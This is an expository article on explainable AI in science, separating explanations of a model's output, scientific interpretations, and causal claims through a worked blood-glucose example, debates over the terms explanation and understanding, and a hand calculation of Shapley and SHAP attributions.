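# Explanation, Interpretation and Causal Claims in Explainable AI

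## Three claims that can follow one prediction

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) research develops methods for finding out why a trained computer model gives the outputs it does. Scientists now apply these methods to models that predict crop yields, seasonal rainfall, personality traits and the activity of drug molecules. Many hope to learn about the crops or molecules rather than the model. Such work can produce three kinds of statement. An explanation states what in the input or the model led to the output. An interpretation states what the explanation means in the terms of the science. A causal claim about the world states that changing one real thing would change another. Bajorath (2025), in *From scientific theory to duality of predictive artificial intelligence models*, drew much the same distinction and observed that XAI studies often blur it.

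### Models that learn from examples

Most of the models discussed here come from supervised learning. Someone collects past cases, each with a list of measurements and a known answer, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a mathematical function until its results come close to the known answers. Each measurement is called a feature, the real quantity the model should predict is the target, and the number the function returns is the output. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model for patients in critical care, where age and existing illnesses are features and the patient's death or survival is the target.

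Much of the trouble with XAI in science starts with confusing a model's target with its output, which is easy to do because training brings the output closer to the target. In a model that predicts patient survival, the target is whether the patient survives, and that does not depend on the output. A clerk who enters the wrong age changes the output without changing the patient's chance of survival.

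Some models are simple enough to interpret directly. In *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) fit a straight line that predicts the mathematics grades of school students in Portugal from their grades in Portuguese, both on a scale from 0 to 20. A student with an average grade in Portuguese gets a predicted mathematics grade of 10.46, and each further point in Portuguese adds 0.77 to the prediction. A teacher can understand both numbers. The researchers then train a neural network, a function made of layers of simple units joined by adjustable weights, on all the recorded attributes of the students. On students kept out of the training, the average squared error falls from 16.0 to 8.9, but a teacher can't interpret any single weight in the network. A large weight may raise the predicted grade, lower it or have no effect, depending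 on all the other weights.

Anyone who has the network can print every weight, so secrecy explains little of this opacity. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace it to the way people build such systems, specifying how a network learns but not what it learns. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) points out that designers can watch all of training without understanding how the network came to learn what it did. Fuller access would therefore not solve the problem by itself.

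XAI aims to make up for this. Its most common tool is feature attribution, which scores each feature for its part in an output or in the model's overall behaviour. The Shapley value is the best-known such score. People want these scores for different purposes. The main aim of the XAI programme run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, was to help users place the right amount of trust in a system, according to *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026). Haufe and colleagues list three other hopes: to find faults in models and their data, to discover unknown relationships, and to learn what to change to get a better result.

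Freiesleben and colleagues divide the purposes more simply. In a model audit, the analyst checks the model against known facts or existing standards. In scientific inference, the analyst tries to learn from the model about the phenomenon behind the data. They want the audit to come first because a scientist relies on the model, whereas an auditor distrusts it. The two purposes also call for different claims. Haufe and colleagues discuss a bank's model that predicts whether a borrower will repay. An auditor may want to know whether entering a higher salary in the application form would change the output. The output may be a poor guide to whether earning a higher salary would make the borrower more likely to repay, because that is a question about the borrower.

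### A blood test after breakfast

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, constructed an example small enough for a reader to check every claim about it by hand. A doctor measures a patient's blood glucose to find out whether the patient has diabetes. The patient should have fasted and has eaten breakfast instead. Let Y be 1 if the patient has diabetes and 0 if not; 15% of patients have it. Let C be the grams of carbohydrate in the breakfast, which vary from patient to patient around a mean of 60 with a standard deviation of 25. The measured glucose G then follows a deliberately simplified rule:

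G = 85 + 0.4·C + 40·Y + noise

The noise has mean zero and a standard deviation of 10, so a healthy patient who has fasted has a reading of about 85. Diabetes adds 40, and an average breakfast adds 24. The reading alone does not distinguish glucose due to diabetes from glucose due to breakfast. Martin and Haufe draw C and Y independently, so neither breakfast nor diabetes affects the other. The causal facts are simpler here than in real medicine and are known in advance, so it is clear whether a claim about them is right.

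The model receives G and C as features and has Y as its target. Martin and Haufe trained theirs on three million simulated patients. They also worked out the best possible predictor, which gives the probability of diabetes for any pair of values:

P(Y = 1 | G, C) = σ(0.4·(G − 0.4·C − 109.3))

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The formula subtracts 0.4 from the glucose reading for every gram of carbohydrate and compares the result with a threshold. After the subtraction, healthy patients cluster around 85 and patients with diabetes around 125. The threshold, which Martin and Haufe round to 109, is a little above the midpoint of 105 because fewer patients have diabetes than don't.

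One patient has a reading of 145 milligrams per decilitre and a breakfast of 100 grams. If the patient had fasted, 145 would be well above 126, the usual criterion for diabetes. But the breakfast accounts for 40 of the 145, leaving 105. That is exactly halfway between the two clusters, so the reading is no evidence either way, and the output is 15%, the same as for a patient about whom nothing is known. If the form had listed an average breakfast of 60 grams with the same reading, the remainder would have been 121 and the output 99%.

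Someone looking at this patient could make three claims:

- The model's output fell because of C.
- The model is correcting the glucose reading for breakfast.
- Breakfast does not protect against diabetes.

All three claims are true in the example. But a reader who knows only that more carbohydrate is associated with a lower output could easily conclude, wrongly, that carbohydrate prevents diabetes. Explaining this mistake requires a few terms from statistics and causal inference.

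### Association and cause

Two variables are associated when knowing one helps to predict the other, whatever the reason. In the example, glucose is associated with both diabetes and breakfast. Breakfast and diabetes are not associated, since 15% of the patients who ate a large breakfast have diabetes, as do 15% of those who ate a small one.

*Causal Inference in Clinical Research* (Bashir, Kebschull and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical study that repeatedly finds, in excellent data, that people with more bookshelves have less gum disease. This is no reason to prescribe bookshelves, because people in a better social and economic position own more books and also see the dentist more often. Their position is a confounder, a common cause of two variables that makes them associated even if neither affects the other. Confounding does not make the association less useful for prediction.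 Bashir and colleagues note that yellow fingertips may predict gum disease well, because smokers have them.

Bashir and colleagues adopt a practical definition of a cause as something that changes an outcome when one perturbs it. An intervention is a perturbation that sets a variable to a value from outside, instead of observing that it has that value. Setting X to x is usually written do(X = x). For example, seeing yellow fingertips on a stranger raises the probability that the stranger has gum disease, but painting the stranger's fingertips yellow does not. In symbols, P(disease | yellow) > P(disease), while P(disease | do(yellow)) = P(disease).

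A causal graph puts assumptions of this kind into a diagram, with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects and no way of following the arrows round in a circle. The graph for the blood test is

C → G ← Y

Intervening on a variable corresponds to deleting every arrow that points into it, because its usual causes no longer determine its value. Leaving out an arrow is also an assumption. Martin and Haufe draw none between C and Y because they assume that breakfast neither causes nor prevents diabetes. *Causal inference methods for systematic reviews* explains that a graph can be tested because it implies which variables should be independent in the data. Martin and Haufe's graph implies that C and Y should be independent, so a strong association between them would be evidence against it.

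Glucose has two arrows pointing into it, which makes it a collider, a common effect of two variables. Conditioning on a variable means looking only at cases where it has a given value, or adjusting for it in a calculation. Conditioning on a collider can make its causes correlated even if they are otherwise unrelated. Among patients with a glucose reading of 145, those who ate little must have another source for their high reading, usually diabetes, while those who ate a lot need not. Diabetes therefore becomes less common in this group as breakfast size increases, from 99% of patients who ate 60 grams to 15% of those who ate 100, although diabetes and breakfast size are unrelated among patients overall.

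That is why the best predictor uses breakfast. C has no association with the target, but it improves the prediction by removing noise from G. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. The error about carbohydrate comes from treating an association that exists only at a fixed glucose reading as an effect of breakfast on disease.

### What would refute each claim

The claim that the output fell because of C is only about the fitted function. We can test it by running the model again with the reading held at 145 and 100 replaced by a different number. With 60 grams, the output is 99% instead of 15%, so the claim holds. If the output had stayed at 15%, the claim would have been false. The test doesn't require a patient, a laboratory or any knowledge of diabetes. The claim would still be true of the model even if someone had invented all the training data.

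This claim does need a comparison, though, which the word "because" often leaves unstated. The output was lower than it would have been for a breakfast of 60 grams, but higher than for one of 120 grams, for which the model would have returned less than 1%. Attribution methods differ partly in the comparison they use, so two methods can give the same feature different scores even when both are calculated correctly. The claim is causal in a sense, because it states what would happen if one thing changed, but that thing is a number fed to a function, and the effect is on the function's output.

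The claim that the model is correcting for breakfast concerns both the data and what they mean. It requires showing that readings rise with carbohydrate among patients with the same disease status, and that carbohydrate and diabetes are unrelated among patients at large. New records could refute either pattern. Suppose that people who already know they have diabetes eat less carbohydrate at breakfast. A small breakfast would then be a sign of the disease, and a model trained on such patients would lower its output for large breakfasts partly for that reason. The statement about the output would still be true, but the claim that the model is correcting for breakfast would be at best half right. The same can happen when a model fits poorly, because an accurate account of what it does need not correspond to anything in the data. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore treat a good fit as a condition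 for learning about a phenomenon from a model.

The other step is to establish what the association means, which more data from the same table cannot do. If a clerk had mislabelled the column, and the numbers under "carbohydrate" were really doses of a steroid, which also raises blood glucose, every association would stay the same. The model would still subtract 0.4 per unit and predict just as well. Only the statement that it corrects for breakfast would be false, and the evidence against it would come from the hospital's records or from someone who knows how the staff filled in the form. This step is easy to skip because a column's name usually seems to tell readers what the numbers measure. *Explainable artificial intelligence for molecular design in pharmaceutical research* (Lamens and Bajorath, 2026) refers to this step when it calls explanation computational and says that interpretation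 requires human intelligence.

Whether a single breakfast protects against diabetes is a question about the causal structure of the world. In the example, the equations show that Y does not depend on C, so P(Y = 1 | do(C = c)) is 15% for every c. Outside a simulation, nobody has the equations. The most direct test would be an experiment that assigns breakfasts at random and compares how many people in each group have diabetes afterwards. A clear difference would refute the claim that breakfast has no effect.

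Carbohydrate and diabetes show no association among patients at large, which is decent evidence, but not proof, that the carbohydrate does no harm. If physically active people ate larger breakfasts and also developed diabetes less often, their activity could cancel out a real harm done by the breakfasts, and the table would look the same. Concluding that there is no harm means assuming that no such cancellation occurs. Causal inference always rests on assumptions that, as Bashir and colleagues stress, nobody can prove from the data alone. A better model would not help either. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that supervised models capture only associations, and that learning about causes requires data from interventions, strong, untestable assumptions, or both.

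Changing a model's input can have a different effect from changing what that input records. If the patient with the reading of 145 had actually eaten 60 grams that morning instead of 100, their blood glucose would have been 16 lower, and the doctor would have measured 129. The model would have subtracted 24 for breakfast, arrived at 105 again, and returned 15%. Editing only the breakfast figure on the form therefore moves the output from 15% to 99%, while changing the actual breakfast leaves it at 15%. Haufe and colleagues describe a similar case, in which the best model cancels a nuisance variable so completely that its output is independent of that variable. They conclude that such examples call into question what it means to say that a model "uses" a feature. Researchers who define explanation have answered that question in different ways.

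## Competing definitions of explanation and interpretation

Suppose a researcher reports that the blood-test model gave a low output because the patient had eaten 100 grams of carbohydrate. This is a claim about the model, an explanation in the sense defined earlier. Many researchers use the terms differently. Some would call this claim an interpretation and reserve "explanation" for what a diabetes specialist concludes from it. Others reverse the two terms or treat them as synonyms. A reader who doesn't notice that the definitions have changed between papers can easily mistake a modest claim about a model for a discovery about a disease.

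### The same words for different claims

Zachary Lipton, a computer scientist, observed in 2018 that "interpretability" covers several distinct ideas. His best-known distinction is between transparency and post hoc interpretability. Transparency means having some understanding of a model's mechanism. Roscher, Bohn and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Machine Learning for Scientific Insights and Discoveries*, quote him as applying the idea to the whole model, to components such as single parameters, and to the training algorithm. Post hoc interpretability means learning something about a finished model from its inputs and outputs, with or without understanding its mechanism. For example, a doctor can read the blood-test model's formula, which relies on transparency, or enter 60 grams instead of 100 and see the output jump, which is a post hoc method.

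Both doctors are studying the model. But Lipton also wrote that the real goal of an interpretation might be to explore the structure of the data, so his "interpretability" covers claims about the model and some claims about the data it learned from. In *Put it to the Test*, Boge and Mosig (2025) build part of their argument on Lipton's remark.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin distinguishes interpretable models from explanations of opaque ones. People can follow an interpretable model's reasoning directly, and she argues for such models where the stakes are high. If people choose an opaque model instead, the explanation they produce afterwards describes how that model works rather than how the world works. Rudin thinks such explanations must be wrong, and Páez quotes her reason in *Axe the X in XAI*: an explanation that reproduced everything the original model computes would equal the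 original, and nobody would need the original any more.

This is a good argument about surrogate models, which are simple models fitted to the outputs of a complicated one, but it does not cover every explanation. For example, the statement "With 60 grams instead of 100, the output would have been 99%" is exactly true of the blood-test model, even though it is far too incomplete to replace the model.

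Roscher and colleagues distinguish transparency, interpretability and explainability in their survey of machine learning in the natural sciences. An approach is transparent if its designer can describe and justify how it gets parameters from data and outputs from parameters. Interpretability means presenting some of the model's properties in terms a person understands. Explainability also requires domain knowledge and depends on what the scientist wants to know, so an algorithm usually can't supply it alone. A score for carbohydrate would thus be an interpretation, while the doctor's remark that the model is correcting for a meal that raises blood glucose would be an explanation.

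Even "transparent" has more than one meaning. Roscher and colleagues call a neural network a transparent model because its structure and input-output relation can be written down mathematically. They deny that its design is fully transparent, since engineers often choose the number and size of the layers by rule of thumb. Neural networks are also the standard example of an opaque model, but the two classifications reflect different definitions rather than a disagreement about any network.

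Pion-Tonachini, Bouchard and colleagues (2021), in *Learning from learning machines*, reverse Roscher and colleagues' usage. For them, explainability is how well people can describe a model's internal mechanics, and interpretability is how well scientists can use the model to learn about the world, including about cause and effect. They warn that much of explainable AI can provide interpretability only incidentally. In their example from astronomy, Ptolemy's and Copernicus's systems predicted the planets' paths very well by fitting circles upon circles to them, but gave little insight into why the planets moved as they did. Newton's mechanics, by contrast, held far beyond the observations that led to it. A model can likewise do well on held-out cases from the same source but fail on cases of a different kind, and extending its success to those cases takes counterfactual reasoning and controlled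 experiments.

The warning is sound, but the definition covers claims that need different kinds of evidence. Showing that glucose readings rise after a large breakfast takes different evidence from showing that breakfast does not cause diabetes. A reader told that a model is "interpretable" in this sense still doesn't know which kind of discovery it supports.

### Interpretation as something one does to an explanation

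Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, define interpretation as the activity of taking an explanation that is hard to understand and producing another that is easier to understand. On their view, every explanation consists of the thing to explain, the statements that explain it, and the reasoning that connects the two. An interpretation can change any of these.

They classify interpretations in three ways, which the formula for the blood test can illustrate:

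P(Y = 1 | G, C) = σ(0.4·(G − 0.4·C − 109.3))

An interpretation is partial if it leaves some part of the explanation unchanged, usually the thing being explained, and total if it changes every part. Erasmus and colleagues imagine an explanation that mentions a variable v throughout. Someone investigates how the system was set up, finds that v stands for radiologically white tissue, and produces a total interpretation by replacing every v with those words. Replacing C with "grams of carbohydrate at breakfast" would also be a total interpretation.

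Interpretations are also local or global. A local interpretation covers only some of the outputs that the original explanation covers. For patients who ate exactly 100 grams, the formula simplifies to σ(0.4·(G − 149.3)), so the model's predicted probability of diabetes exceeds 50% when the reading is above about 149. This rule is easy to remember and exactly right for those patients, but it doesn't apply to anyone else.

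Finally, the new explanation may approximate the old one or be isomorphic to it, which means that it has the same content in a different form. Pretending that everyone ate the average 60 grams gives the approximation σ(0.4·(G − 133.3)). It works tolerably for ordinary breakfasts, but the patient with a reading of 145 after 100 grams gets 99% instead of 15%. For an isomorphic version, take the log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of diabetes divided by the probability of no diabetes:

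log-odds = 0.4·G − 0.16·C − 43.72

This is the same model. A statistician may find it easier to read than the first formula, but a patient probably won't. Erasmus and colleagues argue more generally that understanding one form of a statement does not guarantee understanding an equivalent one, because understanding depends on what the reader already knows. They also note that a decision tree, which is a branching series of simple questions, can imitate a network as closely as one likes. But the trees that imitate useful networks tend to be very large, and limiting their size makes them less accurate.

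Most of these moves lead from one claim about the model to another, but finding out what v stands for requires knowing what someone measured. The definition covers both kinds of move, so a reader cannot tell from it alone whether an interpretation goes beyond the model.

| Usage | What led to the model's output | What that means in the science | What causes what in the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipton | Transparency; post hoc interpretability | Interpretability, when the aim is to explore the data | No separate term |
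| Rudin | Explanation, for opaque models; interpretability, for readable ones | No separate term | No separate term |
| Roscher and colleagues | Interpretability | Explainability | No separate term |
| Pion-Tonachini and colleagues | Explainability | Interpretability | Interpretability |
| Erasmus and colleagues | Explanation, and interpretation that simplifies it | Interpretation, when it gives a variable its meaning | No separate term |

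Most of the disagreement in the table is about terminology. Roscher and colleagues and Pion-Tonachini and colleagues agree that a relevance score describes a model and that a scientist needs more than the score to learn about nature. They attach opposite labels to these two facts, but a careful reader can translate between them. The last column shows a more worrying problem, which is that none of the vocabularies has a word reserved for causal claims about the world. An author using any of them can therefore go from describing a pattern to claiming a cause without changing terms.

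*From Explanations to Interpretability and Back* (Räz, 2024) proposes stating what needs explaining and what does the explaining, instead of relying on the labels. It separates the real system, the data sampled from it, the function from inputs to outputs, the model that computes this function, and the procedure that trains the model. A method that traces an output to the workings of a trained model explains the function by means of the model. Understanding *with* a model requires an explanation of the data or the system in which the model plays some part. Specifying this would prevent many misunderstandings, but it would not distinguish causal claims from other claims about the system, since what the data's columns mean and what causes diabetes are both facts about the system.

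### Whether the methods explain anything

Some philosophers doubt that these methods produce explanations in any established sense. In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Páez (2019) argued that scientific explanations must be true (the factivity requirement) and that nobody can meet this requirement for an opaque model's decisions. He suggested aiming instead for understanding, which scientists already gain from idealised models that are literally false.

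Erasmus and colleagues reply that networks are as explainable as any other phenomenon. They apply four accounts of explanation from the philosophy of science to a network that sorts mammograms into four categories by the density of the breast tissue. The network agreed with expert assessments on 77% of test images.

- On the deductive-nomological account, one explains an event by deducing it from a law and some particular facts. A steel bearing rolls across a table because magnetic fields attract ferrous metals and someone has brought a magnet close. For the network, one lists every weight and connection, adds the pixel values and the rule that the most probable class wins, and deduces the classification.
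- The inductive-statistical account replaces the law with a statistical one, as when a mutated BRCA1 gene explains a patient's breast cancer by making it more probable. Here the training procedure and the training images explain why the network is usually right.
- Wesley Salmon's causal-mechanical account traces the processes and interactions that lead to an event. In a network, these are the signals that pass from node to node.
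- New mechanists look for entities and activities that regularly produce a phenomenon. Nodes and layers are the entities, and signalling is an activity.

None of these accounts sets a limit on complexity. A deduction from a million premises is still a deduction, so a large network is no less explainable than a small one. Erasmus and colleagues call this the indefeasibility of explanation. Larger networks are harder to understand, but understanding depends partly on the person. They conclude that accuracy trades off against understandability, not explainability.

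In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez answers that this claim is either trivial or false. It is trivial if "explanation" means whatever produced the output, known or unknown, and false if it means that someone can always state a true account. He then goes through the four applications. Hempel, who developed the deductive account, did not accept a summary of finitely many particular facts as a law, and Páez thinks a description of a trained network is such a summary, with one sentence for each weight. Hempel also meant his statistical account for individual events, whereas Erasmus and colleagues use it for overall accuracy. Saying that a reliable cat detector will probably recognise a cat doesn't explain how it recognised a particular one. Páez regards the causal signals between nodes as an analogy, because the nodes exchange numbers in a calculation. The computer's circuits contain real physical processes,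 but nobody can match them to the operations in the hidden layers, and different runs use different physical elements.

These objections are not equally strong. The one about laws has some force, although Páez weakens it himself when he calls a model akin to a law of nature because it covers infinitely many pairs of inputs and outputs. He also claims that nobody can verify a network's weights, since many different settings would predict equally well. But this shows only that the data may not determine the weights. Anyone who has the network can read them, so the objection works only against models whose owners keep them secret.

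On James Woodward's account, an explanation shows how the outcome would have been different if something else had been different. This account seems to fit these methods better than any of the four. It matches the test for the claim about breakfast, which is to enter 60 grams and look at the output. Erasmus and colleagues decline to build on it because it makes depth and satisfaction part of explanation. Páez finds it the more natural choice but thinks it has problems of its own. His own proposal still resembles it, since he holds that people understand a system when they can successfully use what they know about it, for example to work out what would happen if something changed.

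Much of this dispute is over the use of the word "explanation". Both sides accept that a complete list of weights would help almost no one understand a model, and both want methods that do help. The disagreement about whether an explanation must be true is substantive. Erasmus and colleagues require an explanation to map accurately onto the world, yet they also say that interpretation by approximation yields a new explanation. Páez points out that surrogate models fail Erasmus and colleagues' own requirement. An approximation that returns 99% for a patient when the model returns 15% is wrong about that patient. One must either relax the requirement of truth or stop calling such approximations explanations.

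*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) proposes a standard of "bounded factivity", which requires truth only within limits that the researcher states openly, as with the simplified models that scientists use elsewhere. Oh adds that a scientist should judge a post hoc method by its relation to the phenomenon as well as to the model. The scientist uses the method to form a hypothesis, tests it on new evidence, and uses the result to help refine both the method and the understanding of the phenomenon. Oh calls this "mediated understanding".

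Oh supports the position by comparing models to human experts, who often judge well but give reasons that don't match what they attended to. We trust them anyway because they are reliable. But this comparison seems to support trusting the experts' judgments, and the dispute is about their reasons. A radiologist's good record supports her diagnosis but, by Oh's own account, gives much weaker support to her explanation of how she reached it. The same would hold for a model with good predictions and a doubtful explanation.

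Oh also sets aside methods that do no better than random attribution, and he reports that Bilodeau and colleagues found this to be true of many popular methods. His defence therefore applies to a method only after someone has shown that it passes a test of faithfulness. The role he gives to new evidence remains persuasive. An approximate explanation can suggest a good hypothesis about diabetes even if it describes the model badly, but the support for that hypothesis then comes from the later experiment.

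### Explaining the model and explaining its success

Boge and Mosig think part of the trouble comes from treating XAI as a single enterprise. In the narrow sense, XAI explains how a model works. In the broad sense, it also looks for the real-world reasons why the model succeeds, such as the processes that produced the patterns in the data.

Boge and Mosig's clearest case comes from particle physics, where researchers trained a network to tell signals from background events. When they added quantities calculated from physical laws, the network hardly improved. When they statistically removed the same information from the data, its performance collapsed. So the network had already been getting this information from the raw data. The procedure, known as data planing, revealed *what* the network used but not *how*, and Boge and Mosig count it as XAI only in the broad sense. Conversely, the information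 bottleneck framework can describe how networks come to generalise during training without identifying what they have found. Many familiar methods, including Shapley values and heatmaps of important pixels, can serve both purposes.

The distinction is useful, but it differs from the one between claims about the model and claims about the world. The finding that a network relied on a certain physical quantity is still about the network. It becomes a claim about particles only when a physicist uses background knowledge to propose what in nature makes that quantity informative. Boge and Mosig accept this step. They say that XAI outputs can "facilitate" scientific explanations but typically aren't explanations themselves, and they want the resulting hypotheses to make testable predictions. This removes much of their apparent conflict with Páez, who denies that the outputs are scientific explanations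 of the model's decisions. They disagree with him mainly about how much the label "explanation" matters.

### Can an opaque model help to explain the world?

Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that the obstacle to learning from a model is usually not its opacity but what she calls link uncertainty, a lack of scientific and empirical evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon. Opacity would be a serious obstacle to science if scientists had to understand a model before learning from it.

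She begins with a simple model, Thomas Schelling's simulation of segregation. Two types of actor occupy squares on a grid. An actor moves to the nearest free square if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other type, and this repeats until nobody moves. The grid ends up segregated, even though no actor required more than 30% of its neighbours to be of its own type. Schelling first worked this out with coins on a checkerboard. Although nothing about the model was hidden, it showed only how segregation *could* arise. To explain why real cities are segregated, researchers needed evidence linking the model to them by showing that such preferences influence where people live. They obtained some only many years later, and it was of limited strength.

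Sullivan argues that ignorance of a model's workings is often harmless. A climate model may need to compute factorials (4! = 4·3·2·1, for example), which a program can do by repeated multiplication or by a procedure that calls itself. A climatologist does not need to know which method the program uses, because the result is the same. Sullivan extends the point to deep neural networks. Scientists know in general terms how they trained and tested a network, and they can investigate which features it relies on. In her view, this is enough for the network to contribute to understanding if the link between the network and the phenomenon it models is well supported.

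Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart reject the analogy because anyone can state the rule for factorials, but nobody can state the rule that a network has learned for recognising handwritten digits. Even if every pixel could only be black or white, a 28-by-28 image would have 2⁷⁸⁴ possible forms, about 10²³⁶, and the standard collection provides correct labels for only 70,000 images. Schelling's case differs too, since he chose his actors' rules himself, whereas a network acquires its rules in training.

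Räz and Beisbart, as Boge and Mosig report, distinguish objectual understanding, a grasp of a subject as a whole, from explanatory understanding, which is knowing why something happens. They accept that a network that reveals new correlations can provide some objectual understanding. For explanatory understanding, they think scientists must know which features the network picks up and how it combines them. Otherwise the network's success may rest on accidental regularities in the data that are unrelated to why the phenomenon occurs.

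AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's network for predicting the three-dimensional structure of proteins, has become the test case. It learned from roughly 170,000 known structures and solved a prediction problem that had been open for half a century. Boge and Mosig use it to argue against Sullivan. They say the network is closely linked to a large amount of good evidence but still does not explain why proteins fold as they do, because it provides no mechanism. Scientists now know far more about protein structures, but not much more about how proteins fold.

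The example is a weaker objection to Sullivan than it looks. The link she asks for connects the causes or dependencies that a model uncovers to those at work in the phenomenon. Accurate structures are evidence of where folding ends but reveal little about how a protein gets there, so by her own standard the link between AlphaFold2 and the *process* of folding is still uncertain. But this defence also supports Räz and Beisbart's view that the quality of the link and the understanding of the model are not separate questions, because nobody can check whether the dependencies a model has found also operate in nature without first knowing what they are.

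Boge and Mosig also disagree with Räz and Beisbart about how much of the model one must understand. Boge and Mosig think it is enough to know what information the model exploits, and data planing shows that one can sometimes learn this without looking inside the model. For AlphaFold2, they cite a study in which Guo and colleagues read the network's low confidence about part of a protein as a sign that this part is flexible, and compared the result with simulations of moving proteins. Guo and colleagues learned something about protein dynamics this way, but only because they had the simulations, which contained the explanatory physics.

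Some of this dispute is verbal, because "understanding", like "explanation", is used in different senses. Kieval and Westerblad, in *Deep Learning as Method-Learning*, use AlphaFold2 to describe a third kind of understanding, the practical understanding of the scientists who design such networks and know which choices make them reliable. They argue that this kind does not depend on explanation. One can accept that AlphaFold2 provides it and still deny that AlphaFold2 explains folding. Specifying which kind of understanding each party means would still leave open the substantive question of whether evidence from outside the model can establish why something happens while the model's own grounds for its predictions remain unknown.

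In *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan (2022) now argues that scientists need both stronger external validation and more transparency about the model when inductive risk, the risk of harm from accepting a false conclusion, is greater. The parties therefore disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. All of them want to know, at least sometimes, which features a model relies on, and scientists most often use feature attribution to find out.

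## What attribution methods compute

Feature attribution methods differ mainly in what they compare a case with. We can show this with the blood test, which is simple enough that we can calculate every score by hand.

A patient might have a glucose reading of 135 after a breakfast containing 110 grams of carbohydrate. Correcting for breakfast lowers the reading to 91, and the ideal predictor gives a probability of diabetes of 0.0007.

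### Shapley values and SHAP

In 1953 the game theorist Lloyd Shapley worked out a way to divide a team's winnings among its players. When researchers apply his solution to a model, the features are the players and the output is the winnings. They first choose a value function v(S), which gives the output to expect when one knows only the features in a set S. The Shapley value of feature j is then

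φ(j) = Σ [ |S|!·(d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

Here d is the number of features, |S| is the number of features in S, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out j. The last bracket is the change in the expected output from learning j after the features in S. The fraction in front is the probability that exactly the features in S come before j in a random ordering of the features. The Shapley value of j is therefore the average change in the expected output from learning j, over all possible orders.

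Martin and Haufe take v(S) to be the probability of diabetes given the features in S. For this patient it has four values:

| What one knows | Probability of diabetes |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.150 |
| C = 110 | 0.150 |
| G = 135 | 0.369 |
| Both | 0.0007 |

Two features can arrive in two orders, so each order has a weight of one half:

φ(C) = ½·(0.150 − 0.150) + ½·(0.0007 − 0.369) = −0.184

φ(G) = ½·(0.369 − 0.150) + ½·(0.0007 − 0.150) = +0.035

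Learning about the breakfast first doesn't change the probability of diabetes, because breakfast alone carries no information about diabetes. Learning about it after the reading lowers the probability from 0.369 to 0.0007. The two scores add up to −0.149, the total change from 0.150 before either fact is known to 0.0007 once both are known. Shapley values always add up to the total change in this way, a property called completeness.

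These scores support statements such as "Averaged over the two orders, learning the breakfast lowered the predicted probability by 0.184." They don't show that erasing 50 grams from the form would raise the output by any particular amount. The minus sign also makes breakfast look protective, but readers can't determine where that sign comes from using the arithmetic alone.

Shapley proved that his formula is the only one with four properties. Besides completeness, these are that interchangeable players get equal scores, that a player who never changes the winnings gets zero, and that the scores for a combination of two games are the same combination of the two games' scores (linearity). But the proof takes the value function as given. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) points out that the choice of value function is often the most consequential one and that the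 four properties don't determine it.

An exact calculation needs v for all 2ᵈ sets of features, which Sarpong and Commey consider generally infeasible beyond about 20 features. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee's SHAP software, released in 2017, therefore includes several shortcuts. Its general-purpose version, KernelSHAP, picks random sets of features to treat as present. It keeps the patient's own values for those and fills in the rest from other patients' records, a step that *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) describes as splicing rows together. It then runs the model on the spliced rows and fits a linear regression that predicts the output from which features were present. A set with k of the d features has the weight

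(d − 1) / [ (number of sets of size k) · k · (d − k) ]

so very small and very large sets count most. Lundberg and Lee proved that with every set included, the regression coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. TreeSHAP, a version for models made of decision trees, uses the structure of the trees to calculate exact values quickly.

### Two ways of leaving a feature out

The table above treats an unknown feature by conditioning. When only the reading of 135 is known, it averages over the breakfasts of patients who have that reading, and these patients tend to have eaten more than average. KernelSHAP by default averages over everyone's breakfasts instead. In symbols, where x is the patient and X a random patient:

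conditional: v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

marginal: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]

The two versions agree when the features are independent, but glucose and breakfast are not. The marginal version pairs a reading of 135 with small breakfasts more often than they occur together in reality, and the model assigns such pairs high probabilities. The value for the reading alone rises from 0.369 to 0.560, and that for the breakfast alone falls from 0.150 to 0.059. The Shapley values become −0.325 for C and +0.176 for G, which are still correct and still sum to −0.149.

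In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argued that marginal scores are true to the model, conditional scores are true to the data, and neither version is better in general. They trained a linear model on health survey records of 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. The model did not use body mass index. The marginal method gave body mass index a score of zero, but the conditional method gave it some credit because it is correlated with the model's inputs.

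Chen and colleagues compared marginal and conditional Shapley values on two tasks. In the first, a model predicted which borrowers would default. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and replaced up to ten of the top features, one after another, with their average values. The predicted risk fell much further with the marginal ranking. In the second task, they took real gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The conditional ranking found more of the 40.

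The loan result is almost guaranteed, because for a linear model with coefficients β and feature means μ, the marginal Shapley value is β·(x − μ), which is exactly how much the output drops when one sets the feature to its mean. The gene result is more informative, but it partly reflects the choice of model. Chen and colleagues used the Lasso, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others, so spreading credit across the group helped. When they switched to an Elastic Net, a linear model that spreads its weights over correlated genes, the marginal scores also reflected the correlations better. Spreading credit also raises the scores of genes that are merely correlated with the right ones. That may be acceptable for a list of candidates to test in the laboratory, but it would be a bad way to find out which genes a model uses.

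Chen and colleagues call the marginal version of the Shapley value "interventional", which can mislead. The intervention sets an input to the model and breaks its link with the other inputs, but it doesn't change the borrower or gene that the input describes. Researchers have also proposed causal versions of the Shapley value, which require a causal graph.

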